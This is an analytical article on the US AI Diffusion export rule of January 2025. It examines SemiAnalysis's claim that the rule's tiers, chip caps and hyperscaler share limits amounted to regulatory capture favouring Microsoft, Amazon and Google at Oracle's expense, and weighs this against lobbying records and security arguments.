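# SemiAnalysis's January 2025 critique of the AI Diffusion Rule as regulatory capture by Microsoft

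## The export rule and SemiAnalysis's estimates of its tiers and caps

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation that limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule's text, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), gave companies until 15 May to comply. They never had to, because BIS announced in May that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

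SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, published *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* on 15 January 2025. In it, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote that the rule "was effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". Regulatory capture means regulation that comes to serve the firms it regulates. Dylan Patel founded SemiAnalysis, and four more contributors share the byline. The post's long free opening explains the rule, converts its limits into numbers of chips and estimates the effect on data centers. Only paying subscribers can read the discussion of winners and losers, which covers Oracle, Nvidia's lost sales and cloud companies' margins in detail.

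Patel and colleagues wrote that US officials believed access to computing power over the next few years would decide whether the US or China led the world. They considered the rule justified if the officials were right, but thought it was shortsighted and would hurt American companies if AI took longer to matter to the world economy.

### Why the US limited AI chips and what the rule added

BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the restrictions on the grounds that China was putting vast resources into modernizing its military and that advanced chips could help. A year later BIS tightened the technical thresholds and added more destinations. It also began requiring a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies whose ultimate parent was in China or another arms-embargoed country.

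Patel and colleagues compared these controls to Swiss cheese. Traders had re-exported restricted Nvidia chips to China from countries that faced no limits. Chipmakers had legally shipped China more than a million chips designed to fall just under the thresholds. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used chips abroad through cloud companies. SemiAnalysis, which tracked data centers site by site, expected about 3 gigawatts of new capacity in Malaysia alone within a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. It could see no use for so much capacity in one place except AI.

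BIS made part of the same case, citing reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It also worried more broadly that, although the earlier rules kept even small numbers of chips from particular buyers, they did little to stop anyone else from gathering enough to train the most advanced models. Others might then steal or divert those models.

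BIS extended the licence requirement to the whole world, so exporting an advanced AI chip to any country would need a licence unless an exception applied. The exceptions depended on which of three groups, informally called tiers, a country belonged to. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, and little changed for them. Tier 3 was Macau and 23 arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, where BIS kept its near-ban. All other countries, including Switzerland, India, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, were in Tier 2, where the new quotas applied.

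Patel and colleagues pointed out that Tier 2 put Singapore, which buys F-35 fighters, alongside Yemen, and they took this as a sign of how much smuggling the US government suspected in Singapore. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, gives a different explanation, which is that US officials thought the governments in Tier 2 had not yet adopted American-style controls on AI chips. That would also explain why Israel and several NATO members were in Tier 2, without any suspicion of smuggling. Not every Tier 2 country lost by the change. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had previously needed a licence for any quantity, and could now get small amounts without one. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand went from free access to a quota.

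BIS looked at the country of a company's ultimate parent when determining its tier, so a data center in Germany with an Indian owner could not use the Tier 1 exception. In the free part of its article, SemiAnalysis gives the example of Volvo, the Swedish carmaker, which would count as Chinese because China's Geely owns most of it. That is correct, but BIS had applied the parent test to Chinese-owned companies since October 2023. The new rule extended the test to companies with Tier 2 owners.

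### Converting the caps into chips

BIS set its limits in total processing performance, or TPP, rather than in number of chips. TPP is a chip's advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. A chip therefore gets no higher score for running twice as fast on numbers half as long. Most discussions of the rule use Nvidia's H100 AI chip as a unit. Its advertised speed is 1,978.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,978.9 × 8, or about 15,831.

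The controls covered data center chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, plus some less powerful chips with high performance for their silicon area. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, fell below these thresholds. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a critique of US AI policy by the research firm Rhodium Group, points out that the H20 did not count against any country's allowance.

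Each Tier 2 country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined. Dividing that by the H100's TPP gives 49,901 H100s, the figure in SemiAnalysis's free text. Rhodium Group reached roughly 50,000 by the same calculation, and the White House fact sheet on the rule also gives 50,000. BIS would presume approval for licence applications up to the cap. Applications beyond it would meet "a policy of denial", according to the law firm Covington's summary, *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025).

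The cap would cover far fewer newer chips. Patel and colleagues calculated a limit of 13,166 of Nvidia's GB300s, which they expected to start shipping in late 2025. Their figure implies a TPP of 60,000 per chip. They added that one cloud company could use up a country's whole allowance by building a cluster of 13,000 GB300s, an investment of about $1 billion.

A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which is 1,699 H100s or about 448 GB300s. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) applies this limit to everything that one ultimate parent company receives in a calendar year, from all sellers together. SemiAnalysis's free text correctly gives the limit as an annual one per customer. The White House described the exemption as covering "chip orders" of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which could suggest that the limit applied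 to each order separately.

The quota counts a chip's advertised speed, which Patel and colleagues say nobody can get out of an H100. They put its best sustained rate on large matrix multiplications more than 25% lower, so a country would use up part of its quota on performance its chips could not deliver. They saw one benefit in this, that Nvidia and AMD would finally have a reason to stop overstating their chips' speed.

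### The routes outside the country cap

The 49,901 figure limited only the chips that buyers obtained through ordinary licences. Several kinds of purchase did not count towards it, so a country could have more chips than that.

Small orders were one of these. If thirty buyers in a country each used their full exemption, they would bring in more computing power in one year than the cap allowed in three. Patel and colleagues called the exemption a loophole, since smugglers might well be working in small lots already. They also doubted that the government could stop the kind of shell-company network that Huawei had used to buy chips and tools. BIS required buyers to certify that they were within their limit and sellers to give notice before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more, and it barred distributors from using the exemption. Treating a parent and its subsidiaries as one buyer does much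 less to limit companies that hide their ownership than companies that disclose it.

A government could also double its country's cap, to 1.58 billion TPP, by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips.

A National Validated End User (NVEU), a company that BIS had authorized to install chips in one named country after a security review, could obtain much larger amounts. Its allowance started at 633 million TPP in early 2025, about 40,000 H100s, and rose in steps to 5.064 billion in 2027, about 320,000. Each company had its own allowance in each country, and several companies could operate in the same country. It is less clear whether this route was open everywhere. In the regulation's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), one passage provides that the US "may" first seek assurances from the host government, while another makes an arrangement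 between the governments a condition. Patel and colleagues thought an agreement would probably be necessary.

The table lists these fixed limits next to the White House's rounded figures. The TPP amounts come from BIS, and the chip counts are those amounts divided by 15,831.2 and 60,000.

| Limit in a Tier 2 country | TPP | H100s | GB300s | White House figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 | 448 | roughly 1,700 |
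| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,901 | 13,166 | 50,000 |
| Country cap with a government agreement | 1.58 billion | 99,802 | 26,333 | 100,000 |
| One NVEU in one country, by 2027 | 5.064 billion | 319,875 | 84,400 | 320,000 |

SemiAnalysis's conversions are correct, but its example of a billion-dollar cluster that exhausts a country's cap assumes that the company building it had not become an NVEU. By the last quarter of 2025, when GB300s were due to ship, an NVEU's allowance would have covered about 26,000 of them, twice as many as in the example.

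BIS created a separate status for the biggest companies, the Universal Validated End User (UVEU). A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Tier 1 could apply for this status to deploy chips across Tier 2 under a single authorization. It had to keep at least 75% of the controlled computing power it owned worldwide in Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. A US company also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. The free part of SemiAnalysis's article states all three limits correctly, while the White House fact sheet mentions only the 7% limit.

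Because the limits were shares, they grew with the company. A firm that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could put 70,000 in Malaysia, another 70,000 in India and up to 250,000 across Tier 2 as a whole. The 70,000 in Malaysia would exceed the country's three-year cap of 49,901, which all buyers without validated status or a small-order exemption had to share. The questions and answers in BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirm that none of the firm's chips would count against that cap.

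Patel and colleagues expected Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta to qualify. They judged that these companies would stay well within the 50% and 75% requirements for years. The 7% limit was tighter. On their data, Microsoft's plans for Malaysia put it very close to the limit, and Oracle was far over. They did not expect the application process to be onerous, but warned that approval from four government departments might take a while. BIS committed to deciding complete UVEU applications within 30 days, "as appropriate". It also wanted 180 days' notice before chips went to a new data center, a delay that the free part of SemiAnalysis's article does not mention.

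### Fewer chips, the same computing power

Patel and colleagues complained that the TPP system "freezes in time" the computing power available to a Tier 2 country that has few validated companies. They cited the fall from 49,901 H100s to 13,166 GB300s as an example, and noted that the number would be even lower for the next generation of chips.

The illustration is weaker than it looks. A GB300 uses 3.8 times as much of the cap as an H100 because its rated performance is 3.8 times as high. The 13,166 newer chips have the same total TPP as the 49,901 older ones, so a country that waited for them would lose no computing power by the rule's measure. Any limit on performance allows fewer chips as each chip gets faster, while a limit on the number of chips would have grown looser with every generation.

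But the country cap did stay fixed while the NVEU allowances grew. BIS set those allowances about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need, and they rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. Over that period, the cap for an entire country goes from a quarter larger than one NVEU's allowance to less than a sixth of it. The complaint is sound on this point, because a country that relied on the cap alone would have fallen far behind.

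BIS said it meant the cap to push companies towards validated status, which came with security requirements. The cap was also somewhat flexible, since chips that wore out or left the country stopped counting towards it, and chips exported before 2025 never counted. BIS fixed the amount only to the end of 2027 and planned annual reviews for later years. These provisions would have done little for a country that had no company able to pass the security review and no agreement with Washington.

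### Model weights

The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations would require a licence, with an exception for companies from Tier 1 that stored them securely. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models no more capable than the best published one. Patel and colleagues doubted that developers could always count the operations, since the total could include computing used to generate synthetic training data.

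### How much the rule would have changed

Patel and colleagues estimated that AI chip purchases would account for more than 5 gigawatts of data center capacity in Tier 2 countries by 2027, though they said not all of it was at direct risk. Government-backed national AI projects made headlines but were too small to matter much globally, and US hyperscalers could keep building within their UVEU shares. The exposed demand came from large sites for non-US companies and from very large sites that developers were proposing wherever power was plentiful, in the hope of attracting an American customer. The Brazilian developer Scala Data Centers, for example, planned a 4.75-gigawatt campus. Patel and colleagues were unsure how the rule would affect projects like that, but thought hyperscalers' interest in them would shrink somewhat.

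The 5-gigawatt estimate is based on SemiAnalysis's own model of the data center market, so readers have to take it largely on trust, although they can redo the chip conversions from the text of the rule. SemiAnalysis does not state in the free part of the article what share of the 5 gigawatts the rule would have stopped.

SemiAnalysis thought the rule might not meaningfully reduce the number of AI chips shipped worldwide. Builders would put more data centers in Tier 1, and chips bound for Tier 2 would go to US hyperscalers operating there instead of local firms. Most of the largest neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, would also be unaffected, since they could expand in Tier 1 and get licences for Tier 2. This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the free text, where SemiAnalysis expected reduced Chinese access to have a large medium-term impact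 on Nvidia and doubted that Western demand would make up for it. SemiAnalysis was more consistent in expecting a few American companies to own more of the capacity in Tier 2, even if the total held steady.

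## The case that the rule favoured Microsoft and hurt Oracle

Patel and colleagues thought this concentration was deliberate. They wrote in the free text that the rule "is designed to significantly advantage Google, Microsoft, and Amazon" over foreign clouds and neoclouds from Tier 2 countries. They considered the rule a net positive for US hyperscalers, but wrote that Oracle "stands to lose the most". Readers can follow most of the argument without the paid part by using the free text, an interview with Patel and a think-tank paper that uses SemiAnalysis's data.

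### From quotas to market power

A cloud company based in Malaysia faced fixed limits on chips whether it relied on small orders, the country cap or NVEU status. Microsoft, as a UVEU, could put chips in any Tier 2 country under one authorization, and its allowance rose as the company grew.

Large American companies would also have found it easier to get approval. Applicants had to meet 19 certification and policy requirements. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Harithas (2025) argued that hyperscalers already had the security and compliance systems that made many of these requirements routine. Tier 2 applicants would face closer scrutiny of their efforts to stop depending on Chinese suppliers, and many had bought Chinese networking equipment because it was cheap.

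The timing also created a risk for cloud companies unsure of approval, because shipments counted towards the limits from 13 January. A company that kept buying chips could use up its allowance and then learn that BIS had rejected its application.

Patel and colleagues made their charge of regulatory capture right after complaining about the rule's monitoring requirement. Cloud providers would have to track what customers were doing on clusters of roughly 10,000 chips or more, to make sure nobody was training a frontier model for China. They argued that this made customer confidentiality effectively illegal and, together with the caps, amounted to regulatory capture. They did not explain in the free part of the article why monitoring would help the three companies they named. The most likely reason is that a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more customers.

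The share limits favoured companies that had built mostly at home, as the major US hyperscalers had, because they had little to change. A company that had grown by building in Tier 2 might have to rearrange its business. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, thought the government had set the 50% and 75% requirements knowing that the world's AI computing power already met them. He said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast on the rule, that the goal was to maintain the existing distribution of computing power.

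Developers had also planned data centers in Tier 2 for local clouds or Chinese customers. They borrow heavily to build these sites and count on tenants moving in quickly. Harithas argued that even a short wait for NVEU approval could leave an owner paying interest on empty racks. Filling the racks with older chips would waste the expensive cooling and power equipment. The owner would probably lease to a company with UVEU status, which could install chips immediately.

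Customers would have had few other suppliers. ByteDance, for example, could not import controlled chips itself, because the rule treated it as Chinese wherever it operated. According to the free part of SemiAnalysis's article, ByteDance could still rent chips from US clouds to run models, though not to train frontier ones. If local clouds ran out of quota, its business would go to companies with room to expand.

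Patel put this more strongly in a podcast interview soon after BIS issued the rule. According to an automatic summary on the website TubeGraph, he said that the rule had "reduced competition massively" and "created sort of a monopoly" for Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google. He compared Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to Henry Ford, whom he said the US government had made rich by having him produce wartime essentials.

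### How the 7% limit treats large and small companies

The part of the rule that separates Oracle from its bigger rivals is the 7% limit on how much of its AI computing power a UVEU can place in any one Tier 2 country. Suppose two American companies each have 40,000 H100 equivalents in Malaysia. If one owns a million worldwide and the other owns 200,000, the Malaysian site is 4% of the first company's total but 20% of the second's, so only the second company exceeds the limit.

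The larger company complies and could add about 32,000 more chips in Malaysia without building anywhere else. The smaller company is far over the 7% limit. To keep all 40,000 of its Malaysian chips where they are, it would have to grow to about 571,000 chips in total, about 2.9 times its present size, and put all of the roughly 371,000 new chips outside Malaysia. If it cannot grow, it has to move 26,000 of its Malaysian chips to other countries.

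So the rule would forbid the smaller company to keep a certain number of chips in Malaysia but let the larger company keep even more there. That is odd if the worry is how much computing power is in Malaysia, but it makes more sense if the aim is to keep most of each company's computing power in trusted countries, which is how Rhodium Group interpreted the requirement to keep 50% in the United States.

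The smaller company might have been able to keep its site by applying for NVEU status. Patel and colleagues wrote that this status was also open to companies from Tier 1 and came with a fixed allowance instead of a share. By the end of 2025 that allowance would have reached about 100,000 H100 equivalents, more than enough for the site in the example. In the free part of the article, they do not discuss whether Oracle could have done this.

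### Oracle and Microsoft in Malaysia

Malaysia is the main evidence for the argument because so much of its new data center capacity did not belong to the biggest American companies. Patel and colleagues counted about 3 gigawatts under construction there. Harithas used SemiAnalysis's data to project a total of about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, up from 100 megawatts in 2023. Under that projection, Malaysia would have the third-largest capacity in the world by 2026, behind the United States and China. Nearly half of the 2027 capacity would suit Nvidia's most advanced AI chips.

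The country cap would have filled little of the space built for advanced AI chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 49,901 of them need about 35 megawatts. Even if the rest of the servers and the network tripled that, the cap would fill only about 6% of the space. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the cap would fill even less of it with them.

Harithas, again using SemiAnalysis's data, expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, or about 18% of the projected total. DayOne, a data center developer formerly called GDS International, was adding 415 megawatts by 2026 and leasing much of it to ByteDance, so the two figures overlap. India had almost as much capacity planned, about 3 gigawatts, but Harithas thought it somewhat better protected because US hyperscalers accounted for more of it.

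Oracle was closely tied to this market. In a later SemiAnalysis article, *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) called ByteDance Oracle's largest customer for AI chips and said that most of Oracle's chips in Southeast Asia were commonly believed to serve ByteDance. The free text of the January article describes Oracle as "way over" the limits but gives no figure.

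Harithas thought Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably break the 7% limit. The $6.5 billion figure comes from Oracle's October 2024 announcement, not from SemiAnalysis's tracking. If Oracle spent money in the same proportions everywhere, it would need about $93 billion of AI infrastructure worldwide for the Malaysian investment to be 7% of the total. This supports his judgement, but it is only a rough check because an investment plan includes buildings and other equipment that the rule did not count.

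Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in SemiAnalysis that Oracle committed to more than 2 gigawatts of data center capacity between November 2023 and January 2025, and leased more in the United States than anyone else over that period. If Oracle had 2 gigawatts of AI capacity outside Malaysia, the 7% limit would allow it about 150 megawatts inside, a small amount in a market where ByteDance alone planned to lease four times as much. But Oracle's Malaysian allowance would rise as it filled its new American leases, so how much the limit hurt Oracle depended on how quickly it filled them.

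The only specific figure for the share of Oracle's capacity planned for Malaysia comes from Patel's interview. According to TubeGraph's summary, he says six minutes into the recording that Oracle had planned to have 20% of its capacity there. Unsupervised Learning's official page for the episode, *SemiAnalysis Founder Dylan Patel on New AI Regulations, Future of Chinese AI*, lists a chapter on Malaysian data centers covering the same minutes but has no transcript.

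The summary may be unreliable. It gives the model threshold in an earlier US executive order as "26 teraFLOPs" when it was 10^26 operations, and it describes the small-order exemption as applying to each transaction when the limit was annual. Even if it reports the 20% correctly, that figure is Patel's estimate of planned data center capacity, whereas the 7% limit applied to the rated performance of chips a company owned. If the two shares were equal, Oracle would need to become 2.9 times as large, like the smaller company in the example above.

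Microsoft's position is harder to reconcile with the argument. Patel and colleagues wrote in the free text that Microsoft could not absorb the excess capacity in Malaysia because its planned investments there already came so close to the limit. In the interview, according to a second summary on TubeGraph, Patel named Microsoft among the large US companies with over 70% of their AI capacity at home that could absorb the excess without breaking the limit. The interview claim could be true of Amazon or Google, but for Microsoft it contradicts the free text. SemiAnalysis does not give any company's Malaysian share in the free text, so readers cannot work out how much room the others had.

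The 7% limit also restricted the hyperscalers as a group. If power use is a fair guide to computing power, UVEUs would need about 25 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide to fill the half of Malaysia's 2027 capacity designed for advanced chips. The brokerage TA Securities similarly wrote, in a note quoted in Focus Malaysia's *AI chip export limits may impact Malaysia’s data centre expansion*, that the share limits would restrict how large Malaysia's data centers could become, depending on the hyperscalers. TechNode Global reported that the note drew on SemiAnalysis's research, so it is not independent support for SemiAnalysis's data.

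### Oracle's objections

Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, attacked the rule in three blog posts, the first two before BIS published it. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024), he called country quotas the worst idea in the draft, because they were based on the assumption that buyers could get chips only from the United States. He thought customers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which he called "Mario's Law" after the video game character. He predicted that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, subsidized by Beijing, would then supply the countries that American companies could not.

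Glueck's second post, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), focused on the burden of becoming a UVEU. Companies would have to meet FedRAMP High, a US security standard for sensitive but unclassified government data. He wrote that thousands of commercial data centers did not meet it and had no reason to. Any US cloud company could make this objection, and it counts against the idea that UVEU status was purely a benefit to them.

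He also claimed that the rule would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80%. Harithas used SemiAnalysis's data to show that Tier 1 had more than 75% of the world's AI data center capacity, so even losing every sale in Tier 2 would shrink that market by much less than 80%.

Glueck wrote in the second post that the rule's supporters in government were claiming to protect US hyperscalers from global competition. He replied, "we don't need a ride, we need government to get out of the way". He did not name or quote the officials, but if he reported their claim accurately, some of them saw an advantage for American clouds as a benefit of the policy.

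Glueck came closest to SemiAnalysis's argument in *America Last?* (2025), published on 4 February, after the final rule. He called the rule "market allocation" and its share limits "50/25/7 percent". A UVEU could put 25% in Tier 2 but no more than 7% in any one country there, so he argued that the limits effectively reduced some 143 countries to three and a half (25 divided by 7 is about 3.6).

The division is correct, but the conclusion holds only for a company that puts the full 7% in every country where it builds. A company could instead put 1% of its computing power in each of 25 countries, and several UVEUs could choose different places. The calculation does show why the rule was difficult for a company like Oracle, whose plans relied on a large presence in one country.

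Glueck had a better argument about how BIS calculated the allowances. Chips that a company used for gaming or business software in the United States increased the number it could send abroad, although domestic use had nothing to do with the risk in the receiving country. He compared this to using more apples at home and getting permission to export more oranges, and said it would create "enormous disparities among vendors". SemiAnalysis identified the same advantage for large domestic companies. Glueck did not accuse any competitor of arranging it, and he listed Oracle with Google, Amazon and Microsoft as companies that could become UVEUs.

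None of the three posts mentions ByteDance or Oracle's investment plans in Malaysia. Harithas thought Glueck kept writing because of the Malaysian problem. Oracle's commercial interest is a reason to check his larger claims about national security against other evidence, though it does not make his arithmetic wrong.

### Whether China could fill the gap

SemiAnalysis agreed with Oracle about who the rule would hurt but disagreed about China. Patel and colleagues called the argument that Huawei and China could use the rule to gain influence overseas "incorrect". Their reasons are in the paid part of the article, but one may be the gap in chip supply. In estimates cited by Harithas, SemiAnalysis projected that China would make 1.8 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025, while American AI labs and hyperscalers would deploy 14.3 million chips that were more powerful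 than Huawei's in the United States alone.

Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy analyst who appeared with Heim on ChinaTalk, made this case more fully. He said Chinese factories were struggling to meet demand at home, and nobody had found a data center outside China that used Chinese-made chips to match the computing power of 10,000 to 20,000 H100s. He added that a cloud company in Thailand would need to rewrite software built for Nvidia's chips and probably lacked the staff to do it. He expected countries wanting to avoid the licensing process to buy Nvidia's H20, which the rule left uncontrolled. In that case, some of the business Glueck feared losing to Huawei would have stayed with an American chipmaker.

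Heim had found two AI models trained on Huawei's Ascend 910 in a database with hardware information on about 260 models. This count is weak evidence of what customers would do once they could no longer buy the chips they preferred. Heim warned against assuming that China would remain unable to fill the gap, and Goodrich expected Chinese chips to improve.

If Huawei could supply Malaysia with good enough chips, the owners of stranded data centers would have an alternative to American hyperscalers, and the hyperscalers would gain much less from the rule. Patel's talk of a monopoly therefore depends on Oracle's main warning being wrong, at least for the first few years.

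### Which companies gained

SemiAnalysis was inconsistent about who the winners were. Its headline names only Microsoft as a winner ("Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears"). The text names Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and in the interview Patel added Meta, which did not run a public cloud and so was not competing with Oracle for customers like ByteDance. The free text does not explain why the headline singles out Microsoft, the one company that Patel and colleagues say had no room left to expand in Malaysia.

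A bigger problem for the monopoly claim is that SemiAnalysis expected large neoclouds, including CoreWeave, Nebius and G42, to be unaffected by the rule. CoreWeave is American and could grow at home, so the hyperscalers would still have faced a substantial competitor for customers who did not need their chips in Tier 2.

G42 is harder to explain, because it is based in the United Arab Emirates, a Tier 2 country. Patel and colleagues noted in the free text that a Tier 2 company needed NVEU authorization to install large numbers of chips even in a Tier 1 country. The interview may explain this. According to TubeGraph's summary, Patel said that G42 had been threatened with losing access to American technology before it partnered with Microsoft. If the partnership kept G42 from being cut off, its example supports the argument that Tier 2 companies would come to depend on American hyperscalers,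 but Patel and colleagues do not make that connection in the free text.

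## Whether the rule was regulatory capture

SemiAnalysis's phrase "regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google" could mean that the rule helped these companies or that they got the government to write it. The usual definitions of capture require more than a benefit to the companies.

The economist George Stigler made the idea of regulatory capture famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He expected industries to seek control over the entry of new rivals, among other things, and quotas on cloud companies in Tier 2 could restrict entry in this way. But he also accepted that governments sometimes impose regulation on an industry that does not want it.

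Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought people often diagnosed capture on thin evidence, and they set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They defined capture as regulation being directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, consistently or repeatedly, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under that definition, a critic would have to show that the AI Diffusion Rule served Microsoft at the public's expense and that Microsoft had worked to bring this about.

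The free part of the article supports only the claim that the rule benefited large American clouds. Patel and colleagues infer from "the spirit and the letter of the rule" that its drafters meant to favour these companies, but they describe no lobbying for it by Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Their outline of the paid part promises a discussion of the "big tech monopoly problem that this regulation brings", and Patel said on the ChinaTalk panel that companies with UVEU status would "benefit massively". Both statements are about the rule's effects. The original charge includes the word "effectively", so Patel and his colleagues may have meant to claim only that the rule benefited these companies.

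### The security case for relying on large clouds

Lennart Heim and Jimmy Goodrich defended the rule on the same panel but agreed that it favoured the hyperscalers. Heim said the new system made life easier for those companies and that everyone else would have a harder time deploying chips around the world. He and Goodrich attributed this to the difficulty of tracking AI chips.

Goodrich said BIS had little capacity for enforcement and did not know where all the data centers and chips were. He described reports that Nvidia had inspected a data center once to confirm that its chips were there, and that the owners then packed everything up and shipped it out. In October 2023, BIS had asked the industry for other ways to prevent diversion, including controls built into the chips, and received a lukewarm response. Goodrich thought that without such controls, the government needed to know where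 the chips were at all times, and that only a scheme like this one would make that possible.

A few large operators would be easier to check than many scattered buyers. Heim said validated companies would have to account for their chips twice a year and let BIS inspect their sites. They might also confirm a chip's location by measuring how long signals took to reach it. He pointed out that a Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia over the internet without smuggling anything, so the government also needed cloud providers to check who their customers were.

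The idea of certifying trusted buyers predated the rule, so BIS could have adopted it without Microsoft suggesting it. Heim said that export control agencies had long used programmes of this kind, and BIS had announced one for data centers in September 2024.

Heim's other argument was that one authorization could replace many licences. Microsoft had needed a separate licence for each shipment of chips to the United Arab Emirates, and UVEU status would let it build there and elsewhere with a single approval. BIS could then spend more time on large or unusual shipments. This argument is good for the Gulf, where the US already required licences, but weaker for countries such as Malaysia, where companies had needed none and even Microsoft would have faced a new requirement.

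The share limits need a different justification. Heim justified them as a way to keep computing power where it already was, at a time when some countries had enough money to draw data centers away from the United States. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, similarly wanted to make sure that AI capacity "does not get offshored like chips and batteries", according to Swanson (2025), in *Biden Administration Adopts Rules to Guide A.I.’s Global Spread*.

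That is industrial policy as well as security policy. A government can openly favour domestic industry without being captured by it, and Sullivan was open about the choice. But preserving the distribution of computing power also helps the companies that own most of it keep their position. The difficulty of tracking chips explains why BIS would certify operators, but not why a certified company's allowance should grow with its size. BIS could have given each company a fixed amount, as it did for NVEUs. Heim and Goodrich therefore make a better case for certification than for the share limits that hurt Oracle.

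Like Harithas, Goodrich thought hyperscalers would find certification easier than smaller companies would, and he added that the hyperscalers already held FedRAMP certification. He expected many Tier 2 companies to fail the NVEU process and many others to pass. He asked whether a small Nepalese cloud provider that could not meet the requirements should have been building an AI data center in the first place.

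However, certification at home might not have helped the hyperscalers overseas. Glueck wrote that no data center abroad met FedRAMP High, because the standard requires a location under US jurisdiction.

### Anthropic's support and its stake

Anthropic, the AI developer that makes Claude, was one of the few companies to support the rule publicly. It urged the government to keep and strengthen the rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which it sent to the Commerce Department on 29 April. Anthropic argued that China could otherwise obtain chips through shell companies in third countries. It cited a case in which Singaporean prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

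Anthropic wanted BIS to consider lowering the limit of 1,700 H100s for unlicensed orders, because an order that size cost about $40 million and could still attract smugglers. It also proposed letting countries with good security move to a better tier. Above all, it opposed any pause while officials revised the rule, since Chinese companies were stockpiling chips ahead of the May deadline.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome. It said in the comment that a chip shortage was limiting American labs and that in the near term the world could not build enough AI infrastructure both in the US and overseas. If foreign buyers got fewer chips, American labs could get more. Anthropic welcomed this effect, writing that the caps and domestic requirements were meant to ensure that the buildout happened "in America and by American firms".

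Anthropic did not share Amazon's position on the rule, although its funding could suggest that it was speaking for its investors. Amazon and Google, two of the companies SemiAnalysis accused of capture, had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had asked the Trump administration two months earlier to reconsider the rule.

The comment came more than three months after BIS issued the rule and is not evidence about who shaped it. It does show that a company could see an advantage in the rule and say so publicly, which was unusual. According to the Washington Post opinion column *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*, hardly any companies had publicly backed earlier export controls, including those that gained when Chinese competitors lost access to technology. Silence from a company that stood to gain would therefore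 have been normal, but Microsoft and Amazon opposed the rule.

### Lobbying and consultation before the rule

News reports from January 2025 describe politicians pressing for the rule and the industry pressing against it. China hawks in Congress had pushed the administration to set clear limits, according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025). Two days before the rule's release, Lin and Ward (2025) reported in *AI chip curbs trigger rare public fight* that a Republican-led House committee had called it a "once-in-a-generation moment" to block Beijing's ambitions. They described a dispute between national security hawks and the largest American technology companies.

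Microsoft lobbied unsuccessfully against the rule, along with Nvidia and Oracle, according to Dangor (2025), in *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker ‘looks forward’ to Trump’s return*. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that Microsoft obtained the rule, but Dangor attributes it to the New York Times and does not say what Microsoft asked for. A company can lobby against a rule as a whole while trying to improve the parts that affect it.

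The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, also opposed the rule before its release. National Daily's *U.S. tech giants urge Biden to rethink sweeping AI chip export restrictions* names Amazon, Microsoft and Meta among the companies ITI represented. Fox News' *Biden looks to limit AI product exports* quotes a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in which ITI's president, Jason Oxman, warned that if the US lost its advantage in AI it would be "difficult, if not impossible, to regain". The day before the release, Oxman asked congressional leaders to overturn the rule if the Trump administration did not. A trade group does not always speak for every member, so the letters are weaker evidence of Microsoft's view than a statement from Microsoft would be.

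The government and the industry disagreed about how much consultation had taken place. The White House described ten months of engagement, including with industry. Glueck wrote that BIS had issued the rule "without any industry consultation". Nvidia's Ned Finkle said the rule had been "drafted in secret", in a statement quoted in *Nvidia says new Biden AI rules undermine US interests* (Combs, 2025). Other industry groups and chip executives made the same complaint, according to Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports*.

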